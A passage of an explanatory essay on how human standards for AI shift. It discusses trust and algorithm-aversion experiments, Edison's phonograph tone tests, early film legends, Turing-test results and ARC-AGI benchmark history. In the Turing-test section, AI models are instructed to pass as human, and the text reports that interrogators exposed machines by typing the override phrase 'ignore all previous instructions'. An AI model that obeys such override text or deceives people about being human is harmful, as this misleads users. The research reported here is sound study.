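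People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves was 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen only their own, but this difference was not statistically significant.

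Part of the problem was that people compared the model with perfection instead of with human forecasters. In the largest study, people who had not seen the model perform expected it to predict the exact rank of 30.4 of the 50 states, and those who had seen it perform still expected about 15. The model got 6.0 right, so the second group was right to have less confidence in it and should have had even less. But human forecasters got only 2.2 right. Even among people who expected the model to make more exact forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

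Later research has made algorithm aversion look less general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes mixed evidence, in which people preferred friends to software for recommending books and jokes but not for every kind of judgment. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger. Jones and colleagues found the opposite of aversion, with participants following chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record helped the chatbots more than the humans.

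### Competence, trust and reliance

These experiments measured rated competence (how good people think a system is) as well as stated trust and reliance. The table shows how each measure differed in four of the studies.

| Study | What one group saw | Rated competence | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, insects | Errors first (experienced users) | Lower | Lower during the task, unclear at the end | Not measured |
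| Nourani and colleagues, cooking | Weaknesses first | Lower for the model's strengths | Not measured | Probably lower |
| Pesenti and colleagues, first experiment | Most errors first | No difference | No difference | Slightly lower on hard images |
| Anthis and colleagues | Errors on easy tasks | Slightly lower | Not measured | No reliable difference |

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was always available and asking it had no social downside. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Increased use of a system therefore doesn't show that people have come to think better of it.

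Repeated surveys track attitudes over longer periods than laboratory sessions do. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which opinions on AI's reliability, data safety and ethics grew further apart. The share of respondents who did not regard using AI at work as cheating rose from 57.1% to 69.4% and then stayed level. But the tools respondents had in mind also changed between waves, and the survey had no fixed reference, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from the respondents themselves.

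*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments, by contrast, last a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. For example, an impression that lasts through 40 photographs may fade over a month of daily use.

### Why rare errors can reduce checking

As a system improves, its users may check it less and complain about it more. None of these experiments measured both checking and satisfaction, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen.

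Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time only if more than about 6% of answers are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 answers | Does the user check? | Errors missed | Minutes lost to checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | yes | 10 | 1,200 |
| 2% | 20 | no | 20 | 400 |

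The better system makes a fifth as many errors, but twice as many go uncaught. The user still saves time and has no reason to start checking again. The change does harm if the errors affect someone else, such as a patient or a reader.

Satisfaction depends on how the system compares with what the user expected. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites researchers who argue that trust depends on people's expectations as well as the outcomes they see. A user who expected 90% of answers to be right, and got 90%, may have been content. If the same user now expects 99% and gets 98%, they may be annoyed by the errors they notice and still not check the other answers. Complaints about a system are therefore poor evidence that its users are being careful.

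Some evidence supports the part of this account about checking. Nourani and colleagues report that users in the insect study tended to look at the explanation when they noticed an error, but not necessarily when the system seemed right. Airport screeners' tendency to miss rare targets may be a related problem.

### When early judgments are reasonable

People can give early answers a lot of weight without being biased. The third answer someone sees is a third of their evidence, while the hundredth is only 1% of it, so a sensible estimate changes a lot at first and then settles.

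It can also be reasonable to react more strongly to an error than to a success. Suppose someone thinks a system has an 80% chance of getting a question right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the rise in their opinion after a success and the fall after an error must balance on average. They consider a success four times as likely as an error, so an error should move their opinion four times as far. This could explain why participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues changed their estimates more often after wrong answers, although the 46% and 32% describe how often people changed their estimates, not by how much.

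The lasting gap in the trivia study may be reasonable too. Without feedback, people rated AI partners about 2.2 points higher than human partners, relative to themselves. If someone gives their initial expectation the weight of k sets of evidence, after n sets it still makes up k/(k + n) of their estimate. With k = 6, the gap would shrink to 1.2 points after five sets and 0.6 after fifteen, close to what Kelly and colleagues found for accurate partners. But the same rule predicts a gap of 0.6 for inaccurate partners, and the observed gap was only 0.2. The rule also doesn't establish whether a general idea of AI deserves the weight of six sets, or 72 answers from the system itself.

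Experiments that change only the order in which people see a system's correct and incorrect answers can separate bias from sensible updating better than most. Someone who treats the answers as a random sample should reach the same final estimate in any order. Someone who suspects that the system is improving should give later answers more weight, and so judge it more favourably if the errors came first. The experienced participants in the insect study were less favourable when the errors came first, which looks like bias. But nobody told them which names were right, and after 21 errors they had some reason to doubt a name they could not verify. Giving participants feedback after every photograph would rule out this explanation.

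Dietvorst and colleagues used another good test, a paid choice between two forecasters, one known to be better. High expectations can explain why people were disappointed with the model, but not why they bet on a forecaster they had just seen perform worse. But participants had limited evidence, since they had seen only 10 or 15 forecasts. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model outperform the other forecaster, the effect remained statistically reliable in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

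For a stricter test, researchers could ask each person what they expect, and how sure they are, before showing them the first answer. They could then work out how far that person's estimate should move and compare it with how far it does. They would also need to allow for people who don't bother to change their answer, since someone who leaves a slider where it was may still have learned something. *The Belief Update Gate* therefore separates whether a reported belief moves at all from how far it moves.

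## Old recordings and images that audiences called lifelike

The trust experiments were too short to show how standards shift over decades, but old recordings and films cover that longer period. They often survive unchanged, along with written accounts of what people thought of them when they were new. However, these early audiences weren't part of experiments, and some of the people who wrote the accounts had something to sell.

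### The Edison tone tests

On 28 April 1916, about 2,500 people came to Carnegie Hall in New York to hear the soprano Marie Rappold perform with a phonograph. Thompson (1995), in *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity*, quotes the New York Tribune's account. A man in white gloves put a record on the phonograph, wound up the machine and left. Rappold then leaned an arm on the cabinet and sang an aria from *Tosca* along with her own recording of it. Now and then she stopped singing while the record played on, and the audience tried to guess which it was hearing.

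Thomas Edison's company staged these recitals, which it called "tone tests," from 1915 to 1925 to sell its Diamond Disc phonograph. Local dealers invited likely customers for free, supplied an inspected machine and a spare, and hired someone to work the lights. In the finale, the hall went dark, the singer slipped away while the record played, and the lights came back on to show the phonograph alone.

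The company sponsored more than 4,000 tone tests between 1915 and 1920, and scheduled over 2,000 for 1920 alone. Attendance is less certain. An Edison advertisement of January 1917 put the total at 300,000, and an undated clipping in the company's archive puts it at two million. According to other figures in the archive, eight stops on a 1921 tour of Washington and Oregon drew 8,750 people, or about 1,100 per stop. At that rate, a total of two million is plausible.

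The company claimed that nobody could tell the singer from the record. One advertisement in Washington state read, "Proved! Yesterday! to Walla Walla! No Difference!" Many newspapers agreed. The Des Moines Times reported in 1915 that nobody in the audience could tell whether they were hearing the contralto Christine Miller or the machine. *Is It Live or Is It Edison?*, by the Library of Congress librarian McKee, quotes a Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, paper that found it "almost an impossibility to decide the difference without watching the lips". In 1919 a Pittsburgh Post writer felt sure of telling the two apart in the dark, until the lights came up and the singer, Rappold, was gone.

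Other critics were less convinced. The Tribune's reviewer mocked the "dumb and unresponsive machine". When Anna Case sang at Carnegie Hall in March 1920, the New York Evening Telegraph called the recorded sound lifelike but said Case had "a little the best of the argument" on tone.

### What the tone tests measured

Some of the praise came from the company itself. Thompson found that several Pittsburgh papers described Rappold's 1919 recital in almost identical prose, and that copy used there appeared two years later in Stanwood, Washington, in a report on a different singer. The Stanwood editor seems not to have adapted the copy to the local event, because the printed story says the singer's voice came from the rear of the auditorium "(or behind the scenes)". A press agent may have written the Pittsburgh Post's confession, which is the best single piece of testimony that anyone was fooled,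 since Thompson's notes cite that article as an example of the recycled copy.

The singers also matched their voices to the machine. In a 1972 interview about the Carnegie Hall recital, Case said, "I gave my voice the same quality as the machine". She was recalling an event from more than fifty years earlier, but reviews from the time give her account some support. The Boston Evening Transcript reported in 1915 that Miller skilfully adjusted the power of her voice to that of the record, and the Telegraph complained that Case was too busy keeping up with her records to think about style. According to the historian David Morton, whom McKee cites, the company picked singers for their ability to imitate their own recordings.

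The live voice was supposed to be the standard for judging the record, but the singers made their voices sound more like the record. A record could therefore match the voice on stage without matching how the singer normally sounded. McKee argues that because the record played continuously while the singer stopped and started, the audience had to judge the singer against the record instead.

The company chose its material carefully too. In *Is It Real Or Is It A Machine?*, a shorter version of the article in Invention & Technology, Thompson explains that the company favoured women's voices, flutes and violins because recording without microphones captured high notes best. A trombone or an orchestra would have been much less convincing. The company also treated the discs to reduce surface noise. Thompson still gives the records considerable credit, because a clean Diamond Disc sounded far better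 than any other recording on sale.

There is no sign that anyone counted right and wrong answers. In a fair test, each listener would have heard, say, 20 short passages in the dark and written down "singer" or "record" after each one. Someone who can't hear the difference will get about 10 right on average and has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. The finale could show at most that people hadn't noticed the singer leave in the dark. According to the website Recording History, some listeners could easily tell the singer from the record and were impressed anyway.

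Thompson thinks it matters little whether audiences mistook the record for the singer. Through the tests, the company was asking them to accept a broader claim, that listening to a record counts as listening to real music. It forbade dealers to call the Diamond Disc a machine, and its model sales talk had the dealer tell a shopper that "The Edison has no tone" of its own. A critic who wrote that the singer was slightly better than the record had already accepted that the two could be compared. The campaign could therefore succeed even with people who clearly heard the difference.

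Listeners' standards also seem to have risen. In 1890 the New York Journal described coin-operated phonographs in hotels as so startlingly realistic that it seemed almost impossible for the voice to come from "wax and iron". In 1914, at a Diamond Disc concert in Woodstock, Vermont, someone played an old Edison cylinder and the audience burst out laughing. That looks like a contrast effect, although the story comes from the Edison company's own magazine and the old cylinder may have been worn. Not every early listener had been impressed, either. In 1878 W. H. Preece told a London audience that the phonograph was to some extent "a burlesque or parody of the human voice".

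### The audience that supposedly fled from a train

In a more famous story of this kind, from early cinema, the Lumière brothers showed Parisians a film of a train pulling into a station, and the audience jumped up and ran because they thought a real locomotive was coming at them. Film histories and magazines have repeated the story for decades.

In *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, Loiperdinger (2004) looked for evidence of the panic and found none in the Paris police files, press reports or the Lumières' published letters. The screenings took place in a basement room at the bottom of steep stairs, which held a little over 200 people. A stampede there would have injured people, and somebody would have reported it. The usual date is also wrong, because the first commercial screening, on 28 December 1895, included no film of an arriving train. Louis Lumière did not shoot the well-known version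 until the summer of 1897.

The picture would also have been hard to mistake for a train. It was silent, black and white, and less than three metres wide. It flickered heavily, and the projector rattled just behind the audience.

People who wrote about such films in 1896 knew they were describing an illusion. Félix Regnault wrote in a Paris magazine that the locomotive grew immense, "as if it were going to crush the audience", and then complained about glaring spots, jitter and abrupt cuts. The writer Maxim Gorky imagined the engine smashing through the hall, then called it "a train of shadows". If a later writer drops the "as if" from these reports, they read like accounts of a panic.

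Filmmakers soon made a joke of the idea. Robert Paul's 1901 comedy shows a countryman running away from a train on a screen, and Edwin Porter made a similar film a year later. In 1916 Gustav Schönwald, who had worked as a projectionist in Berlin in 1896, recalled that people in those days had fled from their seats. This is the closest to eyewitness testimony that Loiperdinger reports, but Schönwald was recalling events from twenty years earlier, and by then the joke was well known. Atlas Obscura's *Did a Silent Film About a Train Really Cause Audiences to Stampede?* suggests that the legend was probably circulating while the film was still showing, which would make it older than the comedies.

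The lack of records doesn't prove that nobody flinched. Loiperdinger accepts that the film gave people a strange experience, partly because the engine grows so fast on the screen that it seems to speed up while it is braking. The film historian Tom Gunning compares the effect to a roller coaster, which frightens people who know they are safe.

The legend that the first film viewers ran for their lives exaggerates how much audiences have changed. If those viewers instead enjoyed a thrill and grumbled about the jitter, people's perception of film may not have changed much. Stories about people who were fooled by ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, need the same check.

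### A film whose digital actors aged

The computer-animated film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* is better evidence because many of its reviews have dates. It opened in July 2001 with a cast of digital humans. Its makers hoped to use the lead, a scientist named Aki Ross, in other films as if she were a real actress.

The Los Angeles Times called the film's characters "photorealistic human beings" in *'Final Fantasy' Sticks to Game Plan* on 11 July 2001. Salon's *Final Fantasy* (2001) described them as "eerily human" two days later. The critic Roger Ebert wrote of Ross in *Final Fantasy* (2001), "we concede she is lifelike, which is the whole point". Movie Mom's *Final Fantasy* (2002) still called the characters "so real" in December 2002.

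Later reviewers described the film differently. Alternate Ending's *Just remember the uncanny valley* (2015), named for the unease people feel at figures that look almost human, calls the same characters "plastic zombies". The reviewer says they look photorealistic in a still, apart from their flat eyes, but horrible in motion because their skin never stretches. Hill's *25 Years Ago, The Spirits Within Banked On The Wrong Gimmick* (July 2026) calls the film "undeniably impressive for 2001" and compares watching it now to "a 100-minute demo for an old graphics card".

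Those phrases exaggerate the reversal, because the early reviewers were not fooled either. The Los Angeles Times joked that anyone who found the characters indistinguishable from real people had "been drinking too much dandelion wine", and compared their romance to "two expensive mannequins kissing in a Macy's window". That comparison from 2001 is similar to the 2015 comparison to zombies. Ebert did not believe "for an instant" that Ross was human. The Portland Mercury's undated review called the film the most photorealistic work ever made but complained that the characters' lips were out of step with their words, a fault that Alternate Ending also mentions. Perhaps critics saw many of the same flaws in both periods but minded them more in the later one.

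Opinion has not moved in only one direction. BGR's *Alec Baldwin's Forgotten Final Fantasy Movie Deserves A Second Look*, also written for the 25th anniversary, says the visuals "hold up far better than most CGI from the time". Vice's *A Look Back at the Folly of Final Fantasy* calls them "still pretty stunning". A handful of reviews does not represent public opinion, however, and later critics may have watched at home on a small screen, which could change how the faces look.

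### Why people called these things lifelike

At least three explanations fit this sort of praise, and each predicts a different result for a blind test in which the same people compared the recording or image with the real thing.

| Why people called it lifelike | Likely result of a blind test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They had met no better imitation, so they missed its flaws | They do badly at first, and improve once they know better imitations | The laughter at the old cylinder |
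| They meant "realistic for a machine" | They do well, and praise it anyway | Ebert's review, and Regnault's list of faults |
| They went along with the show | They do well if something depends on the answer | Schönwald's memory of audiences that "played along" |

The first explanation needs some care, because everyone at a tone test had a real voice to compare with the record, and everyone who saw Aki Ross had met human beings. They lacked a better imitation, which might have taught them where imitations go wrong. RPGamer's *Shenmue*, a retrospective review of a video game, finds that the character models lose some of their lustre only beside those of later games. McKee reports a related idea from the writer Greg Milner, that people today, unlike audiences in 1915, grow up surrounded by recorded and amplified sound and don't expect a recording to sound like life.

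Ebert's review is the clearest case of "lifelike" meaning "realistic for a machine". In consecutive sentences, it calls Ross lifelike and denies that she could pass for human. When the word is used this way, people can keep giving it as the top rating while the things they describe improve. The dispute over rating scales in anchoring research raises the same problem. Edison's company advertised its phonograph as "real music" in 1895. In 1927 a rival, Victor, advertised its new microphone-recorded discs as "Lifelike!" and compared the difference between old and new to that between a horseless carriage and a modern car.

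Schönwald's remark about going along with the show comes from the same recollection that seems to support the train panic. Exhibitors encouraged audiences to play along. In New York, one publicity stunt placed paramedics with a stretcher at the door of a screening. Some people at the tone tests may have just wanted a free concert. In Montesano, Washington, the audience called the singers back for several encores without the phonograph.

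All three explanations could apply within the same audience. It is rarely clear from the documents which one applies, because a reviewer who writes "lifelike" usually doesn't say whether they could tell the recording or image from the real thing.

### Reading old praise for AI

The word "realistic" in an old article about a chatbot or a cloned voice reflects the standards of its time. It is fair evidence that the system was better than the imitations its reviewer knew, but doesn't show much about whether people took it for human. Later scorn also reflects the standards of its time. Hill mocks the publicity for Tilly Norwood, a so-called AI actress, by comparing it with what magazines and newspapers said about Aki Ross in 2001. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the publicity, but it doesn't show how convincing Norwood looks to audiences in 2026.

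These records don't measure how much perception has changed, either. Different people wrote "lifelike" and "plastic zombies," and nobody had asked them the same question.

To measure the change, researchers would need comparable groups of people to judge the same thing under the same conditions at two dates, as in repeated listening tests. They could still begin such a study of *Final Fantasy*, because the pictures survive, but not of the tone tests, even with original Diamond Discs, because the singers who matched their voices to the records are dead.

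## Tests, definitions and forecasts of machine intelligence compared with what followed

Tests, definitions and forecasts of machine intelligence are more exact than film reviews, which rarely specify what the reviewer would have accepted as real. They set out in advance what a machine would have to do, or when it would do it. Nobody can revise them to fit what happened later, so they are better evidence than memory of how hard a task looked before a machine managed it.

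### The AI effect

AI researchers often complain that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credits an early version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

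Some of this change is only in labels. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central to AI and are now ordinary engineering, but people can stop calling a program AI without thinking any less of it. Hofstadter made a stronger claim, according to Scientific American's summary, that people downgrade a skill to a mechanical one when machines acquire it, in order to keep humanity special. In that case, people would be shifting their standards as well as their labels.

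There is little evidence for the motive, and much of it consists of remarks by people in AI. Those who once treated chess as a mark of intelligence may not be the same people who dismissed Deep Blue. Showing that anyone's standard moved would require the same person's view from before and after a machine met it.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had shared that guess had good reason to drop it, even if doing so also protected human pride.

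### The Turing test and ELIZA

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation. In the test as Jones and Bergen (2025) describe it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and each tries to persuade the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Interrogators would then mistake the machine for the human at least 30% of the time. That is an easier target than the 50% Jones and Bergen use, at which interrogators do no better than guessing.

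ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. Many early users supposedly believed that it understood them, and people still call the habit of seeing human qualities in simple programs the "ELIZA effect". Like the story of the audience and the train, these anecdotes don't establish that anyone was fooled, because people can confide in a machine without mistaking it for a person. In the best-known one, which Weizenbaum told ten years later, his secretary began typing to ELIZA and soon asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program.

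The anecdotes don't include pass rates, but researchers can still run ELIZA today. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, interrogators talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, compared with 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

The 2025 study used Turing's arrangement, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side. The participants, 126 students and 158 online workers, played 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes. Some AI models received only background information, such as recent news, and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to play the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world.

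| Machine | How often students took it for the human | How often online workers did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators who weren't paying attention would pick the machine as the human about half the time, so a score near 50% could mean a convincing machine or careless judges. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to distinguish between these explanations. Interrogators usually rejected ELIZA, so they were evidently not choosing at random. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real human.

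Both models without the persona would have passed Turing's 30% mark with online workers and narrowly missed it with students. ELIZA came within three points of the mark with online workers, which suggests that 30% is too low.

Comparing ELIZA's 22% in 2023 with its 23% overall in 2025 can't show whether people have become harder to fool, because the two tests used different kinds of judgment. In 2023 participants judged one partner on its own, while in 2025 they chose between two partners, so guessing would give 50%.

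Many interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human said it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Nobody in 1966 could have reasoned that way, because nobody had used a polite, fluent chatbot. An unchanged program can therefore seem human for a new reason. This also limits relative judgments, because an interrogator who sees both partners together still decides which is human partly from a remembered idea of what AI is like, and that idea can shift.

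Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few tried either. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a partner was human.

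GPT-4.5's pass on the Turing test "barely made the news", according to Scientific American. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and isn't a direct test of intelligence. Critics had argued since 1964 that the test was too easy because human judges are fallible, and others later argued that it was too hard because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. People who held those views before 2025 aren't raising the standard by repeating them now. People who accepted the test until a machine passed it need to explain why they changed their minds, but the limited press coverage doesn't show how many of them there were.

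### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The software engineer François Chollet tried to design a test that machines could not pass with narrow skill alone. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs any particular task. A program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games is skilled, but its skill is little evidence of how fast it would learn something else.

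The first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two more versions have followed.

| Version | What the solver must do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | About 80% (OpenAI's o3, late 2024) |
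| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules or steps | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and the goal of a game without instructions | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 81% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The first two rows compare different kinds of system in places, since contest entries run offline on limited hardware and o3 did not. Even so, the first version lasted about five years, while leading models' scores on the third version rose from almost zero to near the maximum in months.

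Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation makes new versions of its test to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which the foundation calls "definitionally a moving target" (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required longer reasoning, so a puzzle took people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore, set its own goals and plan.

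The foundation also had evidence that the grid puzzles had become a weaker measure. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, the model referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation inferred that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on the solutions, which reduces the need to work anything out during the test.

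Specialised systems raise a similar doubt, because their high scores can be partly the work of people who studied the test closely. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a solver from the company Poetiq that has a model write, run and fix code for each puzzle. An observer objected that this might not transfer to real work, and Poetiq replied that the larger system behind the solver was general. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports public leaderboard scores of 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, and credits them to many separate engineering choices.

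A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how much it can carry over from one move to the next. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning. It finished 96% of levels in fewer moves than the median human tester.

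*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Whether AI has solved the test depends on which set-up counts. The standard one treats every company's model alike, while preserving the reasoning is closer to how a developer would want its model used.

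A single score can give opposite impressions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's score "at once so high and so low" because it beat other AI systems but was far behind people.

### Disagreements about general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

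A system could count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. A company might train an AI separately for thousands of jobs until it did most paid work better than people, even though it needed far more practice than a person to learn each job. Another system might learn new games as fast as people do and still be unable to hold down a job. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if neither has changed their standard.

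The essay *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who argues that the term "AGI" was more useful when the technology was further away. Around 2006, it distinguished a hypothetical general system from a spam filter. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer makes clear what kind of system is meant.

Some contracts still depend on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. If the panel defines AGI only after seeing the system, either company could reasonably suspect that the definition decided the result.

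### When a new requirement is fair

Sceptics sometimes demand a harder test to protect a conclusion they have already reached, and sometimes because they have learned that the old test was a poor measure. Replacing a poor test is ordinary science, but an outsider can find the two motives hard to tell apart.

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions to a theory that only explain old observations and revisions that also predict new ones. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small circles to planets' paths to fit what had already been observed. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, other astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. The essay likens ARC-AGI to the search for Neptune because each version specifies a new ability and a way to measure it.

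But it can take years to find out whether a revision was fruitful. A simpler check is whether someone stated and justified the new requirement before machines met the old one.

| New requirement | When someone stated it | When machines met the old one | Stated first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than fooling human judges | 1964 | 2025 | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2's longer reasoning | March 2025 | Late 2024 | No, unless earlier plans count |
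| ARC-AGI-3's exploration and goal-setting | Preview by August 2025, reasons by January 2026 | Between late 2025 and late 2026, depending on the threshold | Mostly |
| ARC-AGI-4's invention of new ideas | Hinted at in April 2026 | September to December 2026 | Partly |

Two months before the ARC-AGI-3 games were released, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed the abilities they would require. The fourth version, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, is harder to classify. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, but it didn't say how a test would measure such innovation.

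A requirement added after a machine passes a test can be fair, because some flaws in a test become visible only when a machine passes it. Gemini's use of the colour code is a good example, since even someone who thinks Gemini is highly intelligent could accept it as evidence of a leak. Stating requirements in advance doesn't guarantee fairness, because a critic who lists fifty will always have one that the machine hasn't met. It therefore also matters whether the critic has said which result would change their mind.

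The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day ARC Prize released the model's scores. He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, disputing claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Although Marcus wrote this after the model's success, ARC Prize had made a similar point in April, saying that AI reasoning worked best where software could check the answers. His prediction can also be tested, unlike a bare denial that the system is intelligent.

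### Forecasts as records of expectation

Forecasts make it harder to dismiss an achievement afterwards as something experts always knew was within easy reach of a machine. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the one on the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation of OpenAI's proof could take several years. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

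The survey and the September result both appear in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) that compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

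| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
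| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests in the table. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

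One surprise, faster progress in AI generally, could account for most of the five failures in these rows, so they are not independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, some of the misses are very large, including Todd's own. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the sceptic Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

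Anchoring could explain why so many people erred in the same direction, because a forecaster who starts from today's score and adjusts too little will underestimate any score that rises quickly. But Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests other causes.

One was uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between what the slow and fast rates implied. If the slow trend leads to a score of 20% and the fast one to 60%, and both seem equally likely, 40% is a sensible forecast, although it will be too low if the fast trend continues. To an observer this looks like anchoring, but it involves no bias.

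Todd also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and adds two points per period will expect 10% after three more periods, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. This is some evidence against anchoring as the explanation, since warnings don't seem to reduce anchoring, but it is one person's account of his own thinking.

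Anchoring explains the 2054 estimate even less well, because the researchers had no earlier date for such a breakthrough to anchor on. They may have been wrong about what the task required. Todd, who gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Hofstadter made a similar mistake when he guessed that chess required an ability that machines turned out not to need.

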